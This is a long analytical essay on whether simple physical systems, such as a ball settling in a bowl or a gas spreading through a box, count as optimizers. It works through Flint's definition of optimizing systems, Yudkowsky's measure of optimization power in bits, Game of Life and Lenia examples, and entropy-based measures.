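The shared equation doesn't help here, because too many things obey it. A hot drink cools at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. That is gradient descent in continuous time, on a curve that rises with the square of the difference. Whenever the rate of change of a single quantity depends continuously on its present value alone, we can draw a curve that the quantity descends. So anyone who counts the ball as optimizing merely because it obeys the equation has to count the cooling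 drink too.

Chantiel, a LessWrong user, raised a series of cases in the comments on Flint's essay. Almost any leaf will rot into soil, however its parts are arranged at the start. A hot rock cools to the temperature of the air. Flint replied that these end states make up nearly all the states the systems could be in, so they aren't small targets. Chantiel then suggested changes that supposedly don't increase entropy: a leaf drying in the sun turns yellow, a knife gets blunter with use, and a spaceship leaving Earth gets further away.

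Chantiel was wrong about the entropy, because water evaporates from the leaf, cutting warms the blade, and the spaceship's engine burns fuel. Flint's reply may also apply to the knife, since there are far more ways for an edge to be blunt than sharp.

The spaceship is a weaker example for another reason. If someone reverses its direction while it is coasting, without changing its speed, it comes back, so its tendency to get further away doesn't survive that disturbance. Its lack of a destination wouldn't exclude it by itself, because Flint counts a person earning money as an optimizing system, and that has no end point either, since a bank balance has no upper limit.

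One of Chantiel's cases has little to do with physical systems settling into equilibrium. A program shows a welcome message the first time someone runs it and never again. If someone resets the program's record of having run, it shows the message on the next run and not after that. The program therefore ends in the same state whether or not it has run before, and it returns to that state after a disturbance, which is all Flint's definition requires.

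In a later post, *A new definition of optimizer*, Chantiel added more cases. Bread left in a toaster ends up toasted or burnt no matter how someone positions it. A rocket with its engine on ends up without fuel. Two chemicals, A and B, react until only C is left. An animal in a place without food loses weight until it has almost no fat, whatever it weighed at the start. Chantiel found the last case the most jarring because it seems to make an animal desperate for food an optimizer for low body mass.

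Flint avoids calling parts of a system optimizers, so he would have to say instead that the animal and the barren land around it form an optimizing system with starvation as its target. This is still odd, because the only creature in the system that wants anything is struggling against the target. In his house-building example, the builders want the house and their work brings it about.

The same problem arose in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which applies Flint's ideas to Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A pattern called an eater can destroy certain other patterns that run into it and then recover its own shape, and the post compares it to a ball in a valley. The writers at first thought that the empty board was an optimizing system too, because a stray live cell soon dies and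 leaves the board empty again. They corrected the post after noticing that stray cells also die in the empty space around any other finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify by that standard.

One reader of the post was happy to accept the wider result and compared it to a case where two planets in a distant star system are falling towards each other. The whole universe is then an optimizing system with their collision as its target, whatever people on Earth are doing. The reader suggested analysing independent parts of a system separately. Without some such restriction, a room with a hot drink cooling in it would also count as an optimizing system.

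The definition excludes a ball without friction, which never settles, and the gas in the Monkey urn model, which has no tendency to return to an even split. But nearly any process that settles or runs down will qualify under some coarse description, unless the size of the target rules it out.

### The billiard table

Flint's essay excludes the billiard table because a nudge to one ball changes where they all stop. Chantiel asked whether the target could be the set of all states in which the balls are still. Flint agreed that the table qualifies with this target, just as a ball rolling down a hill does. He added that he meant the essay to do without the notion of an optimizer.

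Describing 16 balls on the table takes 32 numbers for their positions and another 32 for their velocities. Friction brings all the velocities to zero, but the balls can stop almost anywhere. The ball in the bowl differs only in that its final position is also fixed.

A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, proposed another target for the table. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the balls would keep moving until they had all fallen into pockets, apart from any that got into a repeating path, so "all balls in pockets" could be the target. On a real table, friction may stop the balls first, but she suggested treating friction as an outside disturbance, in which case the table would tend towards a target it might never reach.

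She made a similar point about Flint's satellite, which he excludes because it doesn't return to its old orbit. Air drag slowly brings a satellite down, so it does tend towards becoming wreckage on the ground. If that is the target, the drag is part of the optimizing system, and any rockets that hold the satellite up are a disturbance. The roles are reversed if the target is the intended orbit.

Whether something counts as optimization therefore depends on both the target and what is included in the system, and Flint's definition has no rule for choosing either. If a system counts whenever some target satisfies the definition, his original claim about the table was wrong. Anyone who still wants to exclude the table needs to explain why a particular arrangement of the balls is the right target.

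### Targets named after the fact

The charge that the definition is too broad is easy to confuse with a weaker complaint, which is that whatever a system does, someone can claim afterward that the outcome was its target. *Defining optimization* compares this to the point that any series of choices maximizes some utility function (a scoring of outcomes). Dovetail doesn't think the complaint is a serious threat, though it expects a good definition to deal with it.

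Flint's definition rules out most targets that people invent afterwards. The exact places where the balls on a table stop after a single shot, for example, are not a target in Flint's sense, because moving one ball would have changed them. "All balls at rest" and the bottom of the bowl are both targets under the definition, and anyone could have named them in advance. Ruling out invented targets therefore does not exclude the ball in the bowl.

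The charge of admitting too much is a bigger problem for measures that look at a single run. *Draft detecting optimization* discusses a measure that takes a ranking of states and gives a high score to a run that ends near the top. Almost any run will score well if someone puts its actual final state at the top of the ranking.

The draft's solution comes from coin tossing. A fair coin is as likely to give 20 heads in a row as any other particular sequence of 20 tosses, yet anyone who saw 20 heads would suspect the coin. Suppose we start out 99.9% sure that the coin is fair and think there is a 0.01% chance that it always lands heads. A fair coin gives 20 heads about once in a million tries and the trick coin gives them every time, so after 20 heads the trick coin is about 105 times as likely as the fair one. A coin that always produces a particular jumbled sequence starts out too improbable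 for seeing that sequence to make it likely, because there are over a million such sequences and we have no reason to favour that one.

The draft uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, to judge which outcomes are special in this way. A short program can produce 20 heads in a row, while most jumbled sequences need a program about as long as the sequence itself. If a system ends in a state with an unusually short description, the draft takes this as evidence that something other than chance brought it there.

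The ball does better on this test than the gas. "Still, at the bottom" is a short description of the ball's final state. "All on the left" is a short description of the gas with 100 molecules, but it describes the gas's starting state. Once the gas has spread out, recording which half each molecule is in usually takes nearly 100 bits. Its final state has a short description only if we record how many molecules are on each side, rather than which half each one is in.

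### Whether so broad a concept is useless

Chantiel had a practical reason for wanting a narrower definition. *A new definition of optimizer* suggests using a formal definition mainly to detect mesa-optimization, in which a trained AI system turns out to be running an optimization process of its own. For that purpose the objection seems right, because a detector that also responded to leaves and toasters would be of little use to an engineer.

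Flint had another use for the definition in mind. He thinks optimizing systems matter because people can move the world into a basin of attraction and then stop intervening, knowing that it will reach the target without them. A toaster is an ideal example, since someone can put in the bread, press the lever and walk away. A definition that excluded toasters would serve Flint's purpose less well, although the term "attractor" would already cover much of what he needs.

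Chantiel's own definition, intended to exclude toasters and leaves, requires an optimizer to perform well on some objective for a reason that generalizes, meaning that the explanation of its success helps people build or understand systems that do well on many other objectives. A toaster fails because knowing how it browns bread doesn't help anyone make paperclips. But the ball may pass, because it settles at the bottom of the bowl when friction has removed its energy and it can go no lower, and the same explanation works for a ball on any smooth surface. The heavy-ball method depends on this, since it uses one rule of motion for whatever function the programmer supplies.

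The same post ends with doubts that the classification matters much. Its example is an alien drone that conquers planets purely by reflex. The drone wouldn't be an optimizer by Chantiel's definition but would be just as dangerous as one, so people worried about danger could look for dangerous abilities directly.

A broad concept can still be useful if it comes in degrees. Every object in a kitchen has a temperature, but cooks find temperature useful because the oven is hotter than the fridge. A yes-or-no category that includes the toaster, the fridge and the cook is much less informative.

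## Optimization as a matter of degree

Flint thinks the ball optimizes, but more weakly than a team of builders does. He places systems on a gradient, with the ball near the bottom because it copes with so few kinds of disturbance.

### A robot in the valley

Flint explains the gradient by adding an intelligent robot to the valley and giving it the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The target and the ball's possible starting places stay the same. Both systems still reach the target if the ball is pushed. A barrier built across the slope would stop the ball on its own, but the robot can lift the ball over it. A ball turned into a cube would also get stuck without help. Flint doesn't say what the robot would do with a cube, but if it can lift a ball over a barrier, it could presumably carry a cube downhill.

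The robot also brings new weaknesses. Cutting a wire or flipping one bit of its memory might stop it working. A flipped bit could even reverse the sign of a calculation, so that the robot carried the ball to the highest point in the valley. Hardly any microscopic change would keep a ball on its own from reaching the bottom. Flint concludes that adding the robot creates more microscopic ways to break the system. This is clearly right if there is a barrier. In an open valley, though, if the robot merely breaks down, the ball still rolls to the bottom unless the robot is holding it.

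According to Flint, a sequence of systems lies between the ball and the robot. He doesn't list them, but some are easy to imagine. A vibrating bowl would shake the ball over low ridges. A motorized ball that turned in a random direction whenever it hit something would eventually get round a wall, and a robot with a camera could go straight to the gap in the wall. It is hard to say at which step optimization begins.

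### Romeo and the iron filings

The psychologist William James used a similar test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card forever and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. Similarly, air bubbles and a frog both rise through water towards the air. An upturned jar traps the bubbles, while the frog explores until it finds its way down and round the rim. James describes the frog, like Romeo, as having a "fixed end" and "varying means".

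James was deciding what psychology should study, and he took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the mark of a mind. He presents the filings and Romeo as different in kind, but some of his other evidence looks more like a gradient. He describes what frogs can still do after an experimenter removes different amounts of their brains. A frog with only its spinal cord wipes acid off its skin, often using its other foot if it has lost the one it would normally use, but it lies on its back without turning over. A frog that also keeps the lowest parts of its brain can turn over, but it slides off a tilted board. One that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres climbs the board and jumps over or swerves round obstacles.

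The barrier in Flint's valley blocks the ball as James's card blocks the filings, and the ball fails the same test. To get out from under the jar, the frog has to swim away from the air for a while. A ball can move away from the bottom only by using up speed it already has, as when it coasts over a low ridge.

The gas gets past barriers better than the ball does. If a partition with a small hole divides the box, the molecules wander until enough of them have passed through the hole to even out the two sides. They always reach the same end state by varying paths, though nothing in the gas is looking for the hole. A scale based on this ability would therefore rank the gas above the ball, but few people would take that as a sign that the gas is closer to having a goal.

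### Three dimensions

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Duality is how far we can separate a part that does the optimizing from a part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system.

| | Ball in a valley | Tree | Robot moving an object |
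|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Low: copes with changes to the ball's position and speed | High: can regrow after someone cuts through the base of its trunk | High for changes to the object, low for changes to the robot's code |
| Duality | Flint gives no score, but the valley could count as the engine | Low: no separate part does the optimizing | High: the robot acts on the object |
| Retargetability | Low: no microscopic change generally gives the ball a new destination | Intermediate: new leaf shapes would require the same genetic change in every cell | High: a few changes to memory can give it a new destination |

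The systems rank differently on the three dimensions. The tree is far more robust than the ball, but the ball may have higher duality. Flint expects a system with high duality to withstand changes to the object but be easily disrupted by changes to the engine. The valley fits this description fairly well, because the ball still reaches the bottom if someone moves it, but not if someone digs a deeper pit on the other side. Flint gives no rule for combining the dimensions into one score, so "weak" is clear only when someone specifies the dimension.

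Robustness also depends on which disturbances we list. The ball reaches the bottom whatever colour it is painted and whatever music is playing nearby. If these count as disturbances, we can make the ball as robust as we like by listing more things that don't affect it.

### Eaters and glider guns

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021) tried to define robustness and retargetability exactly. They match Flint's examples with patterns in Conway's game. The bottle cap corresponds to a block, which stays still, and the satellite to a glider, which travels across the board. Neither is an optimizing system. The ball in the valley corresponds to an eater, which is one. For the ball with a robot, they imagine a mobile eater that looks for patterns to destroy. They therefore count the simple attractor as an optimizing system and then ask how much it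 optimizes.

They call a pattern robust for a property if the board eventually has that property in every context on a list, where a context is the surroundings in which the pattern is placed. A pattern seems more like an optimizing system if the list of contexts is larger and the target property is more restrictive. The mobile eater would do better than the ordinary one because it could deal with more contexts.

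Turning this into a score requires measuring the size of both sets. Krakovna and Kumar consider several methods, including counting the patterns in a set and measuring its Kolmogorov complexity, but find none that is clearly right. Counting doesn't work well on an infinite board. An eater can destroy a glider that approaches on the right path from any distance, which gives infinitely many contexts. A mobile eater could also destroy single gliders on other paths, but mathematicians would count its infinite set of contexts as the same size.

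Their example of retargetability is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Rotating the gun aims it at a different quarter of the board. They count this as a small change because it is simple to describe, even though it moves most of the gun's live cells. By this standard, a ball in a bowl is retargetable too, because carrying the bowl to the other end of a table is simple to describe and gives the ball a new resting place. The ball fails Flint's test only because he asks for a microscopic change.

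Krakovna and Kumar also suspect that there is a trade-off between robustness and retargetability. They describe a pattern that works as a computer and can pursue a different target if someone changes its input. Anything else on the board that changes the input will also divert the pattern from its original target. The ball can't be diverted this way because it has no input. A system can therefore score higher on one dimension and lower on another, which makes it harder to rank the ball, the tree and the robot on a single scale.

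### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a single number. First, rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Then find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome that actually happened. The optimization power, in bits, is

−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome in the best half scores at least 1 bit, one in the best 1,024th at least 10 bits, and one in the best millionth about 20 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the score uses the probability of getting an outcome at least that good without optimization, instead of the share of outcomes that are at least that good.

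To apply this to the ball, we have to supply a ranking, since the ball has no preferences. Suppose that closer to the centre is better. In the earlier example, the ball ends up in a patch with about a millionth of the area of the 20 cm bowl, so it scores about 20 bits against random placement. While the ball is settling, each second adds about 1.4 bits.

Now suppose we use the bowl's ordinary behaviour as the baseline. A ball released in a bowl with friction nearly always ends up in the patch. If the probability is 99.9%, the score is 0.0014 bits, compared with 20 bits against the other baseline, even though the ball does exactly the same thing in both cases.

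Yudkowsky says the baseline should describe what would happen "in the absence of optimization". To apply this to the ball, we would have to decide whether it optimizes before we could measure how much. If rolling downhill is optimization, we should leave it out of the baseline, and the score is 20 bits. If it isn't, we should include it, and the score is about 0.

The score of 0 doesn't show that the ball is passive, either. Any predictable process, including the robot and a chess program, scores about 0 if its own behaviour is the baseline. One reader of Yudkowsky's post made this point about checkers. Researchers had recently written a program that plays the game perfectly, so the argument seemed to imply that playing checkers takes no more optimization than water running downhill. Another reader objected that finding a solution can take optimization even when someone already knows the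 answer.

### Taking away one part

We can avoid some of this trouble by removing a particular part of the system and seeing what changes. The LessWrong wiki's summary of the post describes a similar test, which compares the outcome with what would have happened without the process.

If we replace the bowl with a flat tray, a ball placed at random stays where it is. Compared with the tray, the bowl's shape is worth about 20 bits. If we keep the bowl but remove the friction, the ball swings back and forth forever. At a random moment it has about a 1 in 800 chance of being inside the central patch, so friction is worth nearly 10 bits. We can't add these numbers to get a total for the ball, because it needs both the shape and the friction to settle.

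A robot adds almost nothing in the smooth bowl, since the ball would reach the centre anyway. Suppose a circular wall 10 cm across, too high for the ball to cross, surrounds the centre and encloses a quarter of the bowl's area. Without the robot, only a ball that starts inside the wall reaches the bottom. A robot that always lifts the ball over the wall raises the chance of success from a quarter to nearly 1, a gain of 2 bits. With a wall only 2 cm across, the gain is between 6 and 7 bits.

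In every one of these cases, the shape of the steel bowl is worth more bits than the robot. The bits measure how much difference a part makes in a given setting, so these comparisons are useful, but they don't support the idea that the ball optimizes weakly and the robot strongly.

### Bigger bowls and harder routes

A marble can score very high without doing anything clever. If a smooth crater 1 km across funnels every marble into a hole 1 cm across, the hole takes up one ten-billionth of the crater's area, so a marble scores about 33 bits against random placement. A courier who delivers a parcel to the right one of a million addresses scores only about 20 bits, even if they had to ask for directions and go round a closed road.

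Making the bowl deeper also makes the system more robust. A flick of more than 1.4 metres per second sends the ball over the rim of a bowl 10 cm deep, but in a bowl 10 m deep the ball would stay in after any flick of up to about 14 metres per second. Digging a deeper bowl can therefore make the system both more precise and more robust, while the ball remains as passive as before.

Perhaps the score should also reflect how hard the target is to reach. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a landscape with one hill to a landscape of the same size with many. A random choice is equally unlikely to hit the highest point in either, so reaching it scores the same number of bits in both. But finding the highest of many hills seems to take a more powerful optimizer, because always going uphill may lead to the top of a lower one. Yudkowsky replied that this was a matter of effort, which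 his measure leaves out. He added that a problem can be easy for one kind of mind and hard for another.

Including difficulty would at least lower the marble's score, since every downhill path in the crater leads to the bottom. But difficulty would have to be judged relative to a standard searcher, and nobody in the exchange proposed one.

Yudkowsky has another reason for not describing simple mechanisms as optimizers. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it "wants" to land heads tells us nothing more. He thinks it is useful to describe a system as optimizing when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take, and when no better explanation is available. A ball in a smooth bowl fails this test because we can predict its whole path from its equation of motion. The gas meets the first condition, since we can predict that its molecules will spread out without being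 able to follow them all. It fails the second because counting the molecules' possible arrangements explains the result without mentioning a goal.

The test's result depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human being in the same mechanical way and have no use for the idea of optimization. So the test can explain why people don't bother to call the ball an optimizer, but it can't show that the ball and the human differ in a way that doesn't depend on the observer.

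### Does the ball have a place on the scale?

Some recent papers treat this dependence on the observer as unavoidable. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, only relative to choices about how to describe the system. These include where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which goals count as meaningful. They point out that a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling such goals in or out takes a further principle, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

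An optimization score can depend on the baseline and still be a fact. A passenger sitting on a train is still relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both are facts. Likewise, the ball scores 20 bits against random placement no matter who calculates it. Calling the ball a weak optimizer is incomplete without a baseline, just as the passenger's speed is incomplete without a reference point.

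Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, are more hopeful about a common scale. They studied moving patterns in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life in which cells can be partly alive. The patterns are attractors, since they can regain their shape after some disturbances. The researchers hid parts of the board so that cells got no information from those areas. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the hidden areas, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died soon after meeting one.

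*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) describes a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium. Requiring the system to be far from equilibrium excludes the ball in a bowl, but also Lenia, which has no obvious equivalent of energy. Cool and colleagues wanted to include Lenia's patterns, and suggest placing them on one spectrum with the ball and living things, according to how complex their attractors are. They don't have a general measure of this complexity yet, and say it remains open whether the shape of a basin is enough to provide one.

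Their results show why robustness alone wouldn't be enough. When they hid a small patch of a pattern's own body, the pattern made a large turn only while recovering slowly from severe distortion of its shape. The patches that caused the largest turns were next to ones that destroyed the pattern or changed it permanently, so the ability to steer seemed to go with being easy to kill. One pattern never died in this test, but its turns were comparatively weak, and some patches still changed it permanently or made it grow out of control.

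Cool and colleagues trace the steering of the Lenia patterns to two features. A pattern can face any direction without losing its shape, and some disturbances change the direction it faces. A marble in a level circular gutter has similar features, because it can rest anywhere along the gutter and a flick can move it to a new resting place. They call such features only the raw material for this kind of ability, so their spectrum would need something more to separate the marble from the Lenia patterns.

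### Where the word begins

Even a perfect scale wouldn't settle whether the ball optimizes. The ball could have a little of whatever the scale measures without optimizing, just as a fridge has a temperature without being even slightly hot.

A thermostat has a better claim to being an optimizer than the ball does. It keeps a room near its target temperature when the weather changes, and someone can change the target by turning a dial. Yet *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) observes that most people wouldn't consider a thermostat a true agent, because it merely reacts. Agency is a narrower idea than optimization in Flint's sense, but the example shows that people can accept that a device regulates something well without calling it an agent.

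Flint also needs a cut-off. He excludes the bottle cap and the satellite, includes the ball, and is undecided about the universe, which he calls at most an "extremely weak" case. If optimization is a matter of degree, he has to explain why the word should apply to a case as weak as the ball. His reason is that the ball has the same basic pattern of behaviour as the stronger cases, but his critics think this isn't enough.

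Critics can't refute Flint just by pointing to a large gap between the ball and the robot, because Flint can fill it with intermediate cases such as vibrating bowls and motorized balls. But a smooth series doesn't prove that its two ends are the same kind of thing. Day turns gradually into night, but midnight is not a weak form of day. The philosopher Mark Bedau thinks the marble differs in kind from a system with a goal. If so, widening the bowl would bring the marble no closer to having a goal.

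## Whether equilibrium is a small enough target

Flint's essay has no example of a gas spreading through a box, but his argument about the universe also applies to that case. He thinks a system heading for equilibrium barely optimizes, if at all, because its target, the set of equilibrium states, includes nearly every state it could be in.

### The universe, the rock and the leaf

The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise towards a maximum. Someone could therefore describe the universe as an optimizing system. Its basin would be every possible arrangement of matter and energy, and its target would be the arrangements with the highest entropy.

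Flint rejects this description because the target is nearly as large as the basin. A randomly chosen arrangement of the universe's particles would almost certainly be close to a uniform gas. Only extremely unusual arrangements, such as those with stars and galaxies, fall outside the target. He concludes that the universe doesn't qualify, or perhaps qualifies as an extremely weak case.

His picture of the end state leaves out gravity, which pulls a large enough cloud of gas together into stars and black holes, raising the total entropy. This omission doesn't affect the argument, because the highest-entropy macrostate is by definition the one with the most microstates, whatever it looks like.

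Flint gave Chantiel the same answer about a hot rock cooling in air. He said we have to look at the rock and the air together. Suppose each particle in both has a random energy. The average over 100 particles will typically differ from the expected value by something like a tenth, but the average over 10²⁴ particles will differ by only about one part in a trillion. So almost every way of dividing the energy leaves the rock and the air at practically the same temperature.

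Flint's answer about the rotting leaf is weaker. He said that the leaf, too, ends up in a set of states almost as large as the whole configuration space. But when he discusses the tree, he imagines a sealed region 100 metres on each side and says that most arrangements of its atoms are a hazy gas, while only an astronomically tiny fraction contain soil. That makes soil a tiny target. Rotting raises the entropy because atoms can form soil in more ways than they can form a leaf, but those ways are still a minute fraction of all their possible arrangements. Flint's argument works for things that reach equilibrium, and a leaf that has turned into soil is still far from it.

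The argument is also hard to reconcile with how Flint says he identifies optimization. He writes that he looks mainly at whether a system keeps heading for its target after a disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is. A gas returns to equilibrium after almost any disturbance, but Flint objects that maximum entropy is too probable, which is an objection based on Yudkowsky's criterion.

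### Counting the states of the gas

If each of 100 molecules can be in the left or right half of a box, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. About 96% of them have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left. If that range is the target, Yudkowsky's formula gives about 0.05 bits for reaching it, compared with 1 bit for calling a coin toss correctly.

Now suppose we keep the same molecules and target, but record only how many molecules are on the left and give each number from 0 to 100 equal weight. The target contains 21 of the 101 numbers, so reaching it is worth 2.3 bits.

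The gap is much wider for a real container. With 10²² molecules, the standard deviation of the number on the left is 5 × 10¹⁰. If the target is a band of ten standard deviations either side of the even split, it is 10¹² wide. All but one or two in 10²³ of the arrangements are in the band, so by that count reaching it is worth practically 0 bits. But the band covers only a ten-billionth of the range from empty to full, so if we describe the gas by the share on the left, reaching the band is worth 33 bits. That is more than the 20 bits for the ball in the 20 cm bowl, and the same as for the marble that rolls from anywhere in a 1 km crater into a 1 cm hole.

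The two counts give different sizes for the same macrostate. Only one arrangement has all 100 on the left, so that macrostate's entropy is 0 bits, while about 10²⁹ arrangements have exactly 50 on the left, for an entropy of about 96 bits. Giving every number on the left equal weight treats these two macrostates as the same size.

Equal weights would be right for the Monkey urn model, where every split is equally likely in the long run. The 2.3 bits therefore measure how much more concentrated the target is than the range of splits a gas would pass through if it followed that model's rule. The 0.05 bits compare the target with the splits an ordinary gas already spends its time in.

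Flint's wording doesn't make clear which count to use. The researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory noticed that Flint's essay states the definition in three slightly different ways. Two require a "small" target set, while the third requires only that the basin be larger than the target. The gas fails the stricter wording if we count arrangements, but it passes the looser one because the target contains 96% of the arrangements and the basin contains all of them. Another reader asked whether a system would still qualify if its target left out just one state.

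### A metal bar and a thousand switches

A reader of Flint's essay asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since its temperature evens out from any starting distribution of heat that doesn't vaporize it. Suppose we divide the bar into ten equal pieces that share 100 units of heat. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to share out whole units, and only one gives every piece ten, so an even temperature counts as 42 bits. If we divide the bar into twenty pieces instead, an even temperature counts as 72 bits, although the heat flows the same way.

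The reader then applied both ways of counting to the universe. Counted by macrostates, the universe has an extremely small target, a very thin bath of particles at one temperature, so it is an extremely powerful optimizer that takes almost forever to finish. Counted by microstates, the reader thought Flint had given the universe too much credit as an optimizer. Any one low-entropy microstate is as likely as any one high-entropy microstate, and low-entropy microstates are rare as a group only because there are far fewer of them. There is therefore no reason to exclude them from the target, and including them makes the target exactly as large as the basin.

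We can test this reasoning on the 100-molecule gas by marking 3.5% of its arrangements at random. A gas that starts in a marked arrangement will almost certainly be in an unmarked one after the next step or two, and will then spend about 96% of its time in unmarked ones. The unmarked set is as good a target as "between 40 and 60 on the left" when judged by the number of arrangements, but nobody would think of it as a goal. The even split stands out because people have a simple way to describe and measure it.

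The same reader thought macrostates were almost always the better choice, because they are what people care about. That may be so, but a score based on macrostates is easy to inflate because, as another reader pointed out, we can add dummy variables to any system's description. Suppose we add a thousand on–off switches to the gas and a rule that turns them all off after every step. Each switch doubles the number of possible starting states, but the target still has every switch off. The score for the 100-molecule gas rises from 0.05 bits to 1,000.05, though the molecules are no more evenly spread.

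In case switches seem too artificial to matter, the reader also gave the example of a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. The program scores 8 bits if the variable has 8 bits of memory and 64 bits if it has 64, though the larger variable is no harder to clear in any interesting sense.

### Falling satellites and one-way bottle caps

Flint's verdict on the satellite is right if the target is a particular orbit. But elsewhere in the essay he calls a satellite in orbit an example of a limit cycle, a loop that draws in nearby paths. That is a mistake, because a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit.

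The size of the Johns Hopkins researcher's alternative target, wreckage on the ground, depends on which states we count. If we describe the satellite only by its height, from 0 to 1,000 km, then being within 10 metres of the ground counts as about 17 bits. If we count microstates of the satellite, the air and the Earth together, the wreckage counts as practically 0 bits. This is because each kilogram of a satellite 400 km up gives off roughly 33 million joules by the time it has come down and stopped, nearly all of it as heat, and there are vastly more ways to spread that energy among molecules than to keep it in the satellite's motion.

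She raised a similar problem about the bottle cap, which Flint excludes because the basin and the target are the same set. She imagined a sealed room containing a bottle whose cap lets water molecules in but not out, so that all the molecules bouncing around the room would eventually end up in the bottle. A bottle with an ordinary cap isn't an optimizing system whether or not the basin includes states with water outside the bottle. With the one-way cap, the answer depends on the basin. The bottle isn't an optimizing system if the basin includes only states with the water already inside, as in Flint's example, but it is one if the basin also includes states with water outside, even though it behaves identically in both cases.

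She suggested requiring a basin larger than the target and then judging by the system's behaviour. This works well for both bottle caps. It doesn't help with the gas, because everyone agrees on its behaviour and its basin and disagrees only about how to measure the target.

### When nearly everything reaches the target

The Johns Hopkins researcher started from the same facts about the universe as Flint but drew the opposite conclusion. She argued that a system is a strong optimizer if it has brought nearly everything in its basin into its target. In her view, the system has to move from a larger set of states to a smaller one, but their relative sizes don't matter. She listed house-building among the disturbances that the universe overcomes on its way to maximum entropy.

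We can check her argument against the 100-molecule gas. Suppose we run it many times, starting equally often with each number of molecules from 0 to 100 on the left. At first, 21% of the runs have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left. After a few hundred steps, about 96% do. The gas has brought most of the runs into the target, as she says.

Suppose we start the gas in every arrangement of its individual molecules equally often. About 96% of the runs are in the target at both the beginning and the end, because runs leave the target as often as they enter it. Flint's basin for the universe is every possible arrangement, counted equally. By that count, a process can end with nearly all runs in its target without having increased the share there.

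Her objection is stronger for gases that people actually release. Gas in a canister starts out compressed, in one of the rarest arrangements available to it rather than one picked at random, so it reaches the target only by spreading.

*Defining optimization* offers a way to accommodate this in its discussion of ergodic systems, which, given enough time, visit every part of the state space. In one sense such a system can't optimize, because it doesn't stay anywhere in particular. But physical systems are often ergodic, and people often see what looks like optimization in them, so the page suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a path. The gas could then count as optimizing while it was spreading out of the corner, even if its later wandering didn't count.

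### A measure from physics

One remedy is to measure the size of a set of states as physics does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* describes a classical system by its state space, its rule of motion and a measure, which gives each region of the state space a size. The state space for a gas of n molecules has 6n dimensions, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum.

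The usual measure is ordinary volume in phase space. There is a good reason to single it out, because the motion of an isolated system preserves it, by Liouville's theorem. Daniel C makes the same point in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* about a phase space divided into cells, where the volume of each cell gives the stationary measure, the weighting that the motion leaves unchanged.

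This remedy deals with the dummy switches. Reversible mechanics can't turn off a thousand switches without leaving a record of their settings somewhere else, for example in the heat of their springs. A full description has to include that record, so the set of end states is no smaller than the set of start states. The one-way cap fails for a similar reason, since a passive cap would squeeze a large volume of phase space into a small one. A working cap would need a power source or some other way to get rid of entropy.

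The remedy also reduces the ball's score from 20 bits to practically 0. For the ball, bowl and air together, with a fixed amount of energy, all but about one in 2 to the power of 3 trillion of the available microstates have the ball within the 0.2 mm patch at the bottom. The same would happen to any isolated system, because its motion can't pack a large volume of microstates into a smaller one.

If we ignore the tiny thermal jitter, the ball still scores 0 when we treat it on its own and use a weighting that its damped motion leaves unchanged. The only such weighting puts all the weight on the ball at rest at the bottom, so the bottom counts as the whole space. Any weighting of this kind will give a low score to a system that settles, because the weight is concentrated where the system settles.

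A more promising version measures the volume for only part of the system. Daniel C describes optimization as a fall in the entropy of a part, provided that the entropy of the whole doesn't fall. The ball fits this description because friction shrinks the range of its possible positions and velocities. The gas doesn't fit because its molecules' possible positions spread out. This is the first measure of size that separates the two cases.

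But if we consider the ball alone, a hot rock also counts as optimizing, because its atoms move less as it cools and it occupies a smaller region of phase space. Flint answered that we have to look at the rock and the air together. If we do the same for the ball, and include the bowl and the air, the ball no longer counts.

### The shortest description

Another remedy is to use a description too simple to manipulate. The reader who raised the dummy variables suggested choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler accounts. That would certainly remove the switches.

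*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) uses a kind of entropy, from the computer scientist Péter Gács, that needs no prior choice of macrostates or probabilities. Roughly, the entropy of a state is the Kolmogorov complexity of the small cell of phase space the state is in, which is the length of the shortest program that specifies the cell. That length depends on which computer runs the program, but Daniel C cites an argument that it differs little between any two realistic computers.

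Applying this to the gas supports Flint. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements can have a description that short. The gas therefore almost certainly ends up in an arrangement without one, and this result doesn't depend on anyone deciding that the share of the gas on the left is important.

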